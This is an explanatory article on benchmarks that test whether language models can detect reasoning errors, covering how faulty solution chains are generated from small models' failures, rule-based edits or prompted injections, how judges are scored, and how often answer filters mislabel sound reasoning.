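# Small language models' own reasoning mistakes as test data for error detection

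## What is an error-detection benchmark, and where do its errors come from?

An error-detection benchmark is a collection of worked solutions, some correct and some faulty, that researchers use to test whether a language model can tell the two apart. (A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce new text; ChatGPT runs on one.) Each solution is labeled "correct" or "faulty", and the score depends on how often the model's verdict matches the label.

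One cheap way to get faulty solutions is to use a small language model, meaning a model that costs little to run and is weak at the task by the standards of its day. The model attempts many problems, and the researchers keep the attempts that end in a wrong answer and treat the reasoning in them as wrong. Other methods cost more or produce different kinds of mistakes.

### A solution and its parts

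GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school word problems. In one of them, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, bakes muffins with four, and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she make a day?

- Correct: 3 + 4 = 7 eggs used. 16 − 7 = 9 eggs left. 9 × $2 = $18.
- Faulty: 3 + 4 = 6 eggs used. 16 − 6 = 10 eggs left. 10 × $2 = $20.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) deliberately inserted the error 3 + 4 = 6 to see how a model would respond.

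The written steps are the *chain* (many papers say "chain of thought" or "trace"). The $18 or $20 at the end is the *final answer*, and the *reference answer* is the one the dataset records as right, here $18. The *generator* is the model that writes the chain. The *judge* is the model under test, which assesses whether the chain is correct.

In the faulty Janet chain, the later steps, 16 − 6 = 10 and 10 × 2 = 20, are correct arithmetic but depend on an earlier wrong number. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats the status of such steps as debatable and labels only the *first error*, the earliest step that is wrong. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of solutions to Olympiad-level problems, is stricter and counts any step that rests on a mistake as a mistake too. The Janet chain therefore has one labelled error under ProcessBench's rule and three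 under Hard2Verify's.

### Detecting, locating, repairing

A judge may face three tasks. Detection means giving one verdict on the whole chain. Location means giving the number of the first wrong step, or a code for "no error". Repair means rewriting the chain so that it reaches $18. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) adds a fourth task, naming the type of error.

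A model that can correct a reasoning mistake may still be unable to find it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 chains of reasoning that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of shuffled objects. GPT-4, the best model at finding the mistakes, identified the right step, or correctly reported that there was no mistake, only 53% of the time. But when the researchers told a model where the mistake was, its corrections improved results on all five kinds of puzzle and changed few right answers to wrong ones.

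The pessimistic part of that result is now dated. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) gave the same error-location test to newer models, including reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. On Dyck languages, a puzzle about closing nested brackets in the right order, OpenAI's o3 scored 89%, compared with GPT-4's earlier 17%. On multistep arithmetic, o3 scored 91%, compared with GPT-4's 44%. o3's score was lower on word sorting, at 64%.

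A model can recover from a mistake and reach the right answer without pointing the mistake out. Phan and colleagues inserted an arithmetic mistake at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. On GSM8K problems, three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family gave the correct final answer without correcting the mistake in their written reasoning in 55% to 78% of cases. They explicitly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Phan and colleagues interpret this as silent error detection, and the effect largely persisted in the larger models when the researchers hid the question. Whatever the mechanism, the final answers alone are little evidence of whether these models could identify the wrong step.

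### Why anyone runs the test

The most ambitious motive is *scalable oversight*, meaning methods of supervising the growing amount of AI work that people cannot easily check. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difficulty of checking in *FindTheFlaws*, for which two clinicians answered each of 319 hard medical exam questions and assessed a model's long-form answer to it. The clinicians reported a median of 29 minutes per question, and on 97 questions neither arrived at the answer in the official key. A model that could reliably flag the faulty step would save much of that labour.

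Recchia and colleagues also want a judge to reject a bad solution for the right reason. A judge that reaches correct verdicts through some surface cue may fail on harder problems, and a verdict of "faulty" alone doesn't show whether the judge relied on such a cue. This is a reason to test whether judges can locate errors as well as detect them.

A more everyday use is choosing the best of many solutions that a model has written to one problem. Comparing them with a reference answer doesn't work for a new problem, which has none, or for a proof, which has no short final answer to compare. Pandit and colleagues therefore see judges that check individual steps as a tool both for choosing among solutions and for training better problem-solvers.

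Error detection also matters in tutoring. In *Exposing the Achilles’ Heel*, which introduced the benchmark MWP-MISTAKE, Singh, Nambi and Vineet (2024) point out that a tutor has to find where a pupil went wrong, and that producing the right answer is not enough. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar found that the models they tested struggled to locate the first error in student solutions even when given the reference solution.

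### Three sources of faulty chains

The simplest source of errors is a script that alters a correct reasoning chain according to a rule, such as swapping arithmetic operators. In one chain that Singh and colleagues altered, "12 − 4 = 8" became "12 * 4 = 8". Once someone has written the rule, each new item takes almost no work to produce, and the script can record which step it changed.

The label can still be wrong. If a script deletes a step or shuffles the order, every remaining statement may be true. Singh and colleagues concede that these two rules introduce no explicit error, but they still count the results as mistakes. The altered chain can also look odd. In the operator example, the result stays at 8, so the step becomes 12 * 4 = 8, which is obviously false.

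A second source of errors is a model told to write them. Phan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a question with its correct answer and told it to write natural-sounding working, make an arithmetic error at the earliest plausible step without hinting at it, and then stop. In a sample included in their prompt, Olivia buys 3 packs of 12 markers and the working says "3 × 12 = 38". Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MMErroR*, used GPT-5 in a similar way for questions about images. Each of their reasoning chains contains exactly one error, which may be a misread chart, a misunderstood question, incorrect background knowledge or a mistake in the reasoning itself.

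A model can fit the error to the story around it, which a script cannot. The catch is that models do not always do as they are told, so people have to check the output:

- Shi and colleagues began with 10,000 drafts. Twenty experts, six of them professors, spent 23 days on three rounds of inspection, which left 3,148. A further round of quality scoring left 1,997.
- For one of their five datasets, Recchia and colleagues had a version of GPT-4 corrupt 187 expert-written solutions. After manual review and revision they kept 95, partly because some of the originals had problems of their own. In four of the 95, the corrupted solution still landed on the right answer by coincidence.

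Inserted errors are easier to confirm in programs. Recchia and colleagues also had GPT-4 insert subtle bugs into working code, and they could run each program against existing test cases and keep only those with a confirmed bug.

Rules, or models told to make mistakes, produce *injected errors*. A *natural error* is one that a model makes while trying to solve the problem. Tyen and colleagues show one from PaLM 2, which had to sort the words hypochlorite, ponderosa, phone and credulity. In its fourth step, the model listed credulity, phone and ponderosa in order but dropped hypochlorite. Its last line restored the missing word and gave the correct order, so the chain reaches the right answer despite containing an error.

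Natural errors are easy to generate, since the generator only has to attempt the problem. They are harder to label, because nobody knows in advance whether a given chain has a mistake or where. Tyen and colleagues had at least three people read each chain for four of their five puzzles. Agreement was nearly perfect (about 0.98 or higher on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means full agreement), but they had picked puzzles with unambiguous mistakes that need no expertise to spot. On harder material, Pandit and colleagues report over 500 hours of human labour for 200 solutions, or more than two and a half hours each.

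An *answer filter* avoids that expense. It compares the final answer with the reference answer and keeps the chain as an error item if they differ. This comparison takes almost no effort, which is why a small model's failures are so easy to collect as test data. However, the label is coarser because it covers the whole chain and doesn't locate the error. The filter also assumes that wrong answers stem from wrong reasoning, an assumption Singh and colleagues state openly.

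### Scoring a judge

Suppose a benchmark has 100 chains, 80 faulty and 20 correct, and a judge gives these verdicts:

| | Verdict "faulty" | Verdict "correct" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty chains | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Correct chains | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Four numbers summarise the table.

- The *detection rate* is the share of faulty chains that the judge calls faulty: 60/80, or 75%. Another name for it is recall on errors.
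- The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct chains that the judge calls faulty: 10/20, or 50%.
- *Precision* is the share of "faulty" verdicts that are right: 60/70, or 86%.
- *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, an average that sits closer to the lower of the two: 2 × 0.857 × 0.75 / (0.857 + 0.75), or 80%.

A judge that marks half of all correct chains as faulty and has an F1 of 80% scores worse than one that calls every chain faulty without reading any. The second judge has a detection rate of 100% and a precision of 80%, which gives an F1 of 89%.

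This problem occurs in real data. In most of the puzzle types that Tyen and colleagues used, 85% of the chains have wrong final answers. They scored how well a judge's verdicts predicted those wrong answers, using an F1 score averaged over both classes and weighted by class size. A judge that calls every chain wrong scores 78 on this measure. GPT-4 scored lower, at 73, on the arithmetic chains when it had to name the mistake in one go.

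F1 also depends on the share of chains that are faulty. If the same judge, with its 75% detection rate and 50% false alarm rate, checks 20 faulty chains and 80 correct ones, it catches 15 of the faulty chains and raises 40 false alarms. Precision falls to 27% and F1 to 40%, although the judge has not changed. The detection rate and the false alarm rate stay the same, which is the main reason to report them separately.

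Some benchmarks use the name "F1" for a different formula. Zheng and colleagues define it as the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty chains and accuracy on correct chains. Pandit and colleagues use the same quantity in Hard2Verify but call it Balanced F1 to avoid confusion. For the judge in the table it is the harmonic mean of 75% and 50%, or 60%, and for the judge that marks every chain as faulty it is zero. Hard2Verify also treats "correct" as the positive class, so its true negative rate is the detection rate.

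Balanced F1 reveals a large gap between a judge's two accuracies, which a plain average hides. When Pandit and colleagues asked models to find the first error, Llama-3.3-70B averaged 49% across the two accuracies, which looks like coin-flipping. Its Balanced F1 was only 2.5%, so one of the accuracies must have been close to zero. The weak judges in their study generally failed by accepting nearly everything, the opposite of the lazy judge above.

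A model's score depends as much on the task as on the scoring formula. In Hard2Verify, the open model gpt-oss-20B had a Balanced F1 of 83% for judging whole solutions but 45% for finding the first error in the same solutions.

None of these formulas can make up for a lack of correct chains. MMErroR contains only faulty chains, so it cannot measure false alarms, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. A test set made only of a small model's failures has the same limitation until someone adds correct chains.

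## How are a small model's failures turned into test items?

MWP-MISTAKE (MWP stands for "math word problem") contains 4,961 reasoning chains. Singh and colleagues started with 535 correct chains and altered each in six ways to make 3,210 faulty ones. The other 1,216 come from three small models that got the answer wrong. These form a separate part of the dataset, which has no correct chains.

### Where the problems come from

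The problems come from five existing datasets:

- SVAMP has arithmetic problems up to fourth-grade level, made by slightly varying older problems.
- GSM8K has the grade-school problems described earlier.
- MATH has competition problems in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Singh and colleagues used only levels 1 to 3, from algebra and from counting and probability.
- MATHBENCH runs from basic arithmetic to college level. They took middle-school and high-school questions with answer options.
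- JEEBENCH comes from the entrance exam for India's institutes of technology. They took mathematics questions with a single right option.

The dataset leaves out MATH problems at levels 4 and 5 because they use more specialised notation, and Singh and colleagues judged that putting convincing mistakes into their solutions would take an expert. Small models can produce wrong solutions to these problems without an expert's help, but the dataset excludes the problems for both methods.

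GSM8K and MATH come with written solutions, which serve as the correct reasoning chains. The other three datasets have none, so Singh and colleagues had GPT-4 write them and then checked them by hand.

### Three generators and one prompt

The three generators are Llama-2-7b-chat from Meta, Phi-3-mini from Microsoft and Mixtral-8x7B from the French company Mistral. These "small" models vary widely in size. Phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), Llama-2-7b-chat has 7 billion and Mixtral has 45 billion. Mixtral uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text, so running it takes about as much computation as running a 14-billion-parameter model.

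Singh and colleagues gave all three models the same prompt they had given GPT-4 for the correct chains. The model must write a reasoning chain and a final answer under separate headings, with each step on a new line. It must not state the final answer inside the chain, a rule meant to stop a judge from simply copying the answer. Where the answer would appear, the model must leave only the calculation or write "####", which GSM8K's own solutions use to set off the final answer.

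The answer filter comes next. Because of the "####" rule, the chain that the judge reads usually doesn't include the number that decides the label.

| Source | Correct chains | Altered by rule | Llama-2 | Mixtral | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 154 | 924 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| GSM8K | 93 | 558 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MATH | 150 | 900 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| MATHBENCH | 100 | 600 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
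| JEEBENCH | 38 | 228 | 12 | 19 | 35 |
| Total | 535 | 3,210 | 422 | 389 | 405 |

The round numbers look like quotas, as if Singh and colleagues stopped collecting once they had 100 failures. They don't report how many problems each model attempted, so each model's failure rate can't be calculated from the table.

In the JEEBENCH row, Llama-2 contributes the fewest failures of the three models, even though JEEBENCH is probably the hardest source and Llama-2 is the weakest of the three at reaching right answers in Singh and colleagues' own tests. Something other than ability must have determined these counts. Many of Llama-2's outputs may have been unusable, but that is a guess.

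The generator does not have to be small; a weak model just produces failures faster. In a side experiment, Singh and colleagues applied the same filter to GPT-4 and GPT-4o and collected 100 wrong MATH solutions from each.

### The Gerald problem

Singh and colleagues print all three small models' attempts at a GSM8K problem that shows what the filter lets through. In the problem, Gerald spends $100 a month on baseball supplies during a four-month season. He saves for them during the rest of the year by doing chores for $10 each. How many chores a month does he need to average?

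The reference solution takes four steps. The supplies cost 4 × 100 = $400. He has 12 − 4 = 8 months to earn the money. He therefore needs to earn 400 / 8 = $50 a month, which takes 50 / 10 = 5 chores.

Mixtral and Phi-3 both answer 40. They work out the $400 correctly, divide it by $10 a chore, and stop at "400 / 10 = ####". Forty is the number of chores Gerald needs to do in the whole off-season. Neither model divides it by the eight months to get 5.

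These are real mistakes, and the filter is right to keep them. Every calculation in both chains is correct, but each chain answers a different question from the one asked, so a judge that only checks the arithmetic will find nothing wrong. The first wrong step is also hard to identify. The best candidate is probably the last step, 400 / 10, where the solution should have gone on to a monthly figure.

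Llama-2's attempt restates the problem, includes the observation that Gerald must earn more than the monthly cost of his supplies, and proposes dividing the cost of supplies by the price of a chore. It stops without calculating anything, and its final answer is blank.

The chain left its final answer blank, which doesn't match the correct answer of 5, so it went into the dataset. The label happens to be right here, because Gerald needs to earn only $50 a month, not more than $100, and the stated plan would give 100 / 10 = 10 chores. But the filter didn't check the plan, so it would also have kept the chain if Llama-2 had described the correct method and stopped in the same place.

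### The six rules

The rule-altered chains go through no answer filter. The change itself is the reason for calling them faulty. Singh and colleagues drew up the rules after talking to teachers about common student mistakes. In the Gerald problem they produce the following:

| Rule | What the script does | Result in the Gerald solution |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle numbers | Swaps numbers within the solution | "He has 50 months", because 8 − 8 = 4 |
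| Replace numbers | Puts in random numbers from 0 to 100 | $6 a month, because 32 / 8 = 50 |
| Shuffle operations | Swaps arithmetic operators | 400 − 8 = 50 |
| Insert a step | Adds an unrelated step at a random place | "Therefore, Faye has $60 - $30 = $30 left." |
| Shuffle steps | Reorders the steps | The $50 a month comes first, the 8 months last |
| Delete a step | Removes one step | The line 12 − 4 = 8 disappears |

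Singh and colleagues concede that the last two rules create no explicit error. Each rule alters each of the 535 correct chains once, so these two account for 1,070 of the 3,210 altered chains, or one third.

The inserted step is also a borderline case. Singh and colleagues describe such distractions in their appendix as "not inherently erroneous", and the arithmetic, 60 − 30 = 30, is correct. But Gerald's problem doesn't mention anyone called Faye, so a sentence about her that begins with "therefore" doesn't follow from anything in the problem, and most readers would call that a flaw in the reasoning.

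The chain with the deleted step and Mixtral's attempt both lack the line about the eight months. In the altered chain, the next line still divides 400 by 8 and reaches 5, so a teacher might ask for the missing line but would be unlikely to mark the answer wrong. Mixtral never accounts for the eight months and gets 40. MWP-MISTAKE gives both chains the same label.

The number and operator rules usually produce a false equation, such as 32 / 8 = 50, and leave the lines after it unchanged. A small model's own mistake, by contrast, can change every line that follows.

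Another problem from Singh and colleagues shows the contrast. It asks for the fifth number when the three-digit numbers made from 1, 3 and 5 are listed from greatest to least. The answer is 153. The correct solution starts by noting that there are 3! = 6 such numbers (3! means 3 × 2 × 1). The rule-altered version changes this to "135!=1". The small model correctly lists all six numbers, but when it rewrites them in order, it leaves out 315 and puts 351 ahead of 513. It then picks 135, which is fifth in its new list.

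### What changed between the two versions

Singh and colleagues first posted the work on 16 June 2024 and published a later version at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, in the summer of 2025. The later version adds SVAMP and more judges. The important difference for the small models' chains is the reason given for the label.

In 2024, Singh and colleagues wrote that they were "assuming incorrect answers stem from incorrect reasoning" and described no human check of the small models' reasoning chains. In 2025, they acknowledged that correct steps could occasionally lead to a wrong answer, and reported that five volunteers had therefore read the chains to make sure each contained a mistake.

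Having volunteers read the chains is a clear improvement, but Singh and colleagues report little about it. They split the dataset into five equal parts and gave one to each volunteer, so only one person read each chain and agreement between readers can't be calculated. They also don't report how many chains the volunteers rejected, which would have directly measured how often the original assumption fails. Other studies have better data on that question.

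The number of chains each volunteer read is also unclear. It was about 240 if they read only the small models' chains, or nearly 1,000 if they read the entire dataset, as another sentence in the 2025 version suggests.

The item counts don't help. For the four sources that appear in both versions, every count is the same in 2025 as in 2024, down to the 12, 19 and 35 JEEBENCH chains. That is 1,116 small-model chains before the check and 1,116 after it. There are at least three ways this could have happened:

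- The volunteers found a mistake in every chain.
- They rejected some chains, and Singh and colleagues replaced them with other failures to fill the quota.
- The check took place before June 2024 and the first version simply left it out.

The judges' scores are weak evidence that some chains were replaced. On the small models' MATH chains, the F1 scores of all four large judges that appear in both versions rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The same judges' scores didn't change on the rule-altered MATH chains. They also didn't change on the small models' JEEBENCH chains, where the counts aren't round and there may have been no spare failures to use. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if someone had replaced doubtful chains where spare ones were available. Rerunning the judges on only the small models' MATH chains could also explain some of the rise, and neither version gives enough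 information to tell.

A human reader checked the 2025 labels, but as far as the first version shows, the 2024 labels relied only on the filter. A study that cites MWP-MISTAKE should state which version it used.

### LaBoR: keeping the failures that models don't recover from

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, replace the single answer filter with a stricter series of filters for their benchmark, LaBoR. It tests whether a model can recover from a faulty opening that is presented as its own thinking. The model has to continue from there and passes if it still reaches the right answer. It isn't asked to judge the chain.

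The problems come from recent mathematics competitions, 100 in all. Liao and colleagues left out a well-known set of multiple-choice science questions because a model can guess the right option. (MWP-MISTAKE has two multiple-choice sources, so lucky guesses are possible there.) The generator is a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. The procedure has four stages:

1. The 7B model writes up to eight openings for each problem. An opening ends when the model writes "Alternatively", which often marks a change of approach. Liao and colleagues discard openings that never reach this word, on the grounds that they are probably sound. This leaves 667.
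2. They cut the model's thinking off at the end of the opening and make it answer at once. If the answer is right, they drop the opening. This leaves 495.
3. They add the word "Alternatively" to each remaining opening and let two models continue from it: the 7B model that wrote it and a 14B model from the same family. If either one reaches the right answer, they drop the opening as too easy to recover from. This leaves 301.
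4. They pick one opening at random for each problem that still has any. This leaves 53.

No one reads the openings at any stage to check for mistakes. Liao and colleagues chose this because finding the first error in a competition solution takes an expert, and because they wanted to be able to rebuild the benchmark from new problems once models had mastered the current version.

Some evidence suggests that the forced answer in the second stage carries useful information. In a separate experiment on 38 competition problems, Liao and colleagues compared the 7B model's attempts by whether the answer it gave straight after the opening was right. When that early answer was wrong, the full attempt's final accuracy was 40 percentage points lower on average. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap, because it was still 33 points among the easiest problems and 43 among the hardest.

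Still, a wrong early answer may come from an error in the opening, or the opening may be correct but not far enough along to give an answer. The second stage can't distinguish these cases.

The third stage selects hard problems as well as the bad openings it is meant to find. If a question is too hard for the 7B and 14B models, they will fail from any opening, so even a good one will survive. The results are consistent with this. The best of the eight open models that Liao and colleagues tested, Qwen3-235B-A22B, solved only 47% of the 53 problems, and the faulty opening made no difference to its score. Most of the others lost accuracy when they had to continue from the opening, typically about 4 to 11 points.

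Human labels would settle the question, but only two of the 53 openings have them. The first is convincing. In a geometry problem, point D lies between E and C with DE = 2, but the opening gives EC as CD − 2 instead of CD + 2, so everything that depends on that length will be wrong.

The second is much less so. The problem is to colour the 12 small segments of a 2 × 2 grid red or blue so that every square has two sides of each colour. The annotation lists two mistakes:

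- The opening supposedly goes wrong by assuming that each square has two shared and two unshared sides. But in a 2 × 2 grid that is true.
- It considers treating the segments as points in a graph, which the annotation criticises as needlessly abstract. That may be a poor strategy, but it isn't an error, and the model itself doubts the idea in the next sentence.

The printed opening counts the segments and states the colouring rule correctly, and it stops before starting to solve the problem. It looks like an unfinished start that two small models couldn't complete. Two examples are far too few to estimate how common this is among the other 51, but they show that LaBoR's filters can let through an opening with no mistake in it.

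### Wrong answers as examples in a prompt

*LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) collected failures to test whether a model solves and checks problems better after seeing a few wrong solutions next to the right ones. It usually did, even without an explanation of what had gone wrong. The experiment needed eight wrong solutions per dataset.

Alazraki and colleagues collected the failures from models that were, in their words, "no longer state-of-the-art", and matched the model to the difficulty of the problems. They used an early 30-billion-parameter Llama model for GSM8K and Llama 2 7B for ASDiv, another set of school problems. For the algebra questions in AQuA, many of which come from postgraduate admissions tests, they used the newer Llama 3 8B. After the usual answer filter, they discarded empty and partial answers and took the first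 eight remaining.

That extra condition would have excluded Llama-2's attempt at the Gerald problem. It takes almost no extra work to apply, and it removes the cases where a wrong final answer is least informative about the reasoning.

All eight GSM8K examples are genuine failures, and they show how varied a small model's mistakes can be even on easy problems. In one, a bag holds 200 hockey cards, 800 football cards and 750 baseball cards. The model correctly works out the numbers of football and baseball cards but leaves the hockey cards out of the total, giving 1,550. As with Gerald, the solution is incomplete even though each calculation is right.

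Another example starts with a box of 50 donuts. Bill eats two, a secretary takes four, and his colleagues steal half of the rest, which leaves 22. The model has the colleagues steal 25, half of the original 50, and ends with 23. The subtraction is also wrong, because 50 − 2 − 4 − 25 is 19. The model seems to have left out the secretary's four. For one version of their prompt, Alazraki and colleagues had GPT-4 write explanations of the errors. Its explanation here mentions only the first mistake and places it in the wrong line.

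Alazraki and colleagues also tested models as judges, which required more than eight solutions. They had Llama 2 7B answer the test questions in GSM8K and ASDiv, and Llama 3 8B those in AQuA, and kept both the right and the wrong answers. This differs from MWP-MISTAKE, where the correct chains come from the source datasets or from GPT-4 and only the faulty ones come from small models. When one model writes both kinds, a judge can't tell them apart by recognising the author's style.

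AQuA questions are used without their answer options, and those whose answer isn't a number are dropped. This makes answers simpler to compare automatically and leaves less room for lucky guesses.

However, they mention discarding partial answers only for the prompt examples, and at least one of the answers they gave to judges is unfinished. It responds to a problem in which one aquarium has 4 snails and another has 32. The difference is twice the total number of fish in both aquariums, and each aquarium has the same number of fish. The correct answer is 7 fish in each. The unfinished solution calls the number of fish x but never solves for it. With one style of prompt, the judge marked the solution correct and gave its answer as 14, a number that appears nowhere in it. With the other two styles, the judge marked it incorrect because it never reaches a number.

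## Does a wrong answer mean that the reasoning was wrong?

An answer that really is wrong usually means that the reasoning was wrong. But an answer filter only checks whether a model's output matches the recorded answer, and a sound reasoning chain can fail that check in several ways. How much this matters depends largely on how often the generating model fails. If the filter rejects 2% of sound chains, those chains will make up about 1% of the error items from a model that fails 60% of the time, but more than a third of the error items from a model that fails 3% of the time.

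### From a wrong answer to a wrong step

Take a problem with exactly one right answer. A chain will reach that answer if it meets three conditions:

1. It reads the problem correctly.
2. Every step follows from the problem or from earlier steps.
3. The last step gives the quantity that the problem asks for.

It follows from logic alone that a chain with a wrong answer must have broken at least one of these conditions. The third condition is easy to forget. Mixtral broke it in the Gerald problem by giving the number of chores for the whole off-season.

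Singh and colleagues need more than this logic, because their filter looks for a mismatch with the reference answer. A mismatch can arise in other ways:

- The reference answer is wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, give an example from SVAMP. The question says that you had 14 bags of cookies and then asks how many bags of cookies you have. The recorded answer is 2.
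- The question is ambiguous or contradicts itself. In a GSM8K problem that Vendrow and colleagues rejected, ten stalls have 20 cows each, and Mr. Sylas divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". How many cows are in eight of the stalls? With twenty stalls the answer is 8 × 22 = 176, and with ten it is 8 × 24 = 192.
- The software doesn't recognise a right answer. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, found a GSM8K question for which the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00".
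- The software picks out the wrong number. The same grader took the last number in each response, which was sometimes only a figure repeated from the question.
- The output is cut off or blank, like Llama-2's attempt at the Gerald problem.
- The model makes a slip in copying the result. Its chain reaches 18, say, and its final answer is 81.

In the first four cases the reasoning can be flawless. (For an ambiguous question, this assumes that the chain takes a reading that a careful person might also take.)

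Unfinished chains are harder to classify. For error detection, it makes more sense to count them as faulty only if something in them is wrong, because a judge asked to find the mistake in a chain that breaks off after three correct steps has nothing to point to. Someone who thinks a solution must answer the question will still call such a chain faulty. Mixtral's chain is different because it presented a partial result as the answer.

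A copying slip is a mistake, but the judge may not be able to see it because MWP-MISTAKE separates the final answer from the chain. For example, a chain for the Gerald problem could end correctly with "50 / 10 = ####" and be followed, under the separate heading, by a final answer of 6. The filter would keep this chain as an error item, although every line the judge reads is right.

### Why weak generators give cleaner labels

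Let *e* be the generator's true error rate, meaning the share of its chains that contain a mistake, and let *f* be the chance that the filter rejects a sound chain. Assume for now that every chain with a mistake ends in a rejected answer.

Out of 1,000 chains, 1,000*e* are faulty, and the filter rejects all of them. The other 1,000(1 − *e*) are sound, and the filter rejects a fraction *f* of those. Sound chains therefore make up this share of the rejected ones:

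(1 − *e*)*f* / ((1 − *e*)*f* + *e*)

With *f* at 2%, the formula gives the following:

| True error rate | Faulty chains per 1,000 | Sound chains rejected | Sound share of all rejected chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600 | 8 | 1.3% |
| 30% | 300 | 14 | 4.5% |
| 10% | 100 | 18 | 15% |
| 3% | 30 | 19 | 39% |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of wrongly rejected chains roughly doubles, while the number of real mistakes falls by a factor of 20. Error items from a strong generator are therefore much less reliable.

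In practice, researchers know how many chains the filter rejected, but not *e*. If the filter rejects a fraction *m* of all chains, the share of rejected chains that are sound is *f*(1 − *m*) / (*m*(1 − *f*)). *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study that labels chains by their final answers, reports rejection rates between 6.1% and 49.4% in six sets of test results on GSM8K and MATH. If *f* were 2% throughout, sound chains would make up about 31% of the rejected ones at the lowest rejection rate and 2% at the highest. This calculation isn't possible for MWP-MISTAKE because the small models' failure rates are unknown.

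The formula also shows why the side experiment with GPT-4 and GPT-4o needs more care than the main dataset. Those two models fail less often on the same kind of problem, so a larger share of the reasoning the filter collects from them is likely to be sound.

However, weak models may also be worse at following format instructions, which would raise *f*. For complete solutions, this is unlikely to cancel the advantage, because the filter would have to reject 97% of the sound chains from the generator in the top row to make that generator's error items as contaminated as those in the bottom row.

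Unfinished outputs are a bigger problem because a weak model can produce many of them. If 100 of its 1,000 attempts break off before any mistake, and 60% of the other 900 contain one, the filter collects 540 faulty chains, about 7 complete chains with no mistake, and all 100 unfinished ones. About one in six of the collected chains then contains no mistake.

Unfinished outputs are easy to remove. *Auditing the Judge* excludes outputs that were cut off or ended in a generation error, along with problems whose reference answer the software couldn't read. These exclusions removed 1,682 of 63,876 records (2.6%).

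### How often is the reference answer wrong?

The value of *f* depends partly on the source dataset. Vendrow and colleagues gave 300 GSM8K questions to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model seemed to get wrong. They removed 26 questions as badly written and corrected the answer to one more. These 27 questions are 9% of the sample, although their introduction gives 5% for GSM8K. SVAMP had a similar rate, with 27 questions removed and 3 answers corrected out of 300. MultiArith, another set of school problems, had 3 questions removed and 3 answers corrected out of 174.

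These counts are minimums, because the method misses any bad question on which all the models agree with the reference answer. Truong and colleagues started from the same group's annotations, which mark 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as invalid. Their own expert then found 16 more, though they define "invalid" more broadly, to include questions the software grades badly.

*KisMATH* (2025) reports a much lower figure, 2%. Among 1,000 random GSM8K test questions, it found 11 with wrong reference answers and 9 that were ambiguous. It checked only the questions where OpenAI's o3 disagreed with the reference answer, whereas Vendrow and colleagues checked a question if any of several models disagreed.

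The lower figure is probably the better guide to *f*, because an ambiguous question does no harm if the generator reads it as the writer intended. The value of *f* depends on how often a good solution ends in a different answer from the recorded one, which happened for o3 on roughly 2% of the questions. The 2% in the table above is therefore realistic for GSM8K's reference answers alone, before counting any mistakes by the software that compares answers.

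The effect on strong models is large, as the formula predicts. On most of the fifteen benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues examined, bad questions and labels accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the bad questions were fixed and second from the top afterwards. Llama-2's ranking would be much less sensitive to such a correction, since most of its failures are presumably real mistakes.

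The SVAMP items in MWP-MISTAKE most need checking, because the problems are easy and one in ten of those that Vendrow and colleagues sampled was bad. Mixtral and Phi-3 contributed only 20 SVAMP failures each. If these two models solve most SVAMP problems, bad questions could account for a fair number of the 40 failures, unless the volunteers who read the reasoning chains for the 2025 version caught those questions.

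### How often does software reject a right answer?

The best measurements of this come from research on *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a way of training models in which a program checks each final answer and rewards the model if it is right. The program does the same job as an answer filter, so it can make the same mistakes.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference, and these agreed closely with human judgements on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were right. But the checkers rejected an average of 14% of the right answers, and as many as 22% on the hardest dataset. Rule-based checkers have trouble recognising equivalent answers such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

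When collecting error items, rejecting a right answer does more harm than accepting a wrong one, because it puts a sound chain of reasoning among the errors instead of only losing a usable item. If *f*, the share of right answers that the checker rejects, were 14% instead of 2%, the share of sound chains among the collected items would rise from 1.3% to 8.5% for the generator with a 60% error rate, and from 39% to 82% for the one with a 3% error rate.

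Huang and colleagues also found that the checkers rejected more of the stronger models' right answers. They attribute this to complex problems that only the stronger models can solve and whose solutions the checkers misjudge. Weak generators have a further advantage because the right answers they reach tend to be easier to check.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure in *TinyV*. They had a 7-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family answer more than 250,000 problems four times each. Among the responses with a properly marked final answer, a widely used checker rejected 226,000. Two other language models then rechecked the rejected answers and agreed that 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of these by hand and disagreed with the models on only one.

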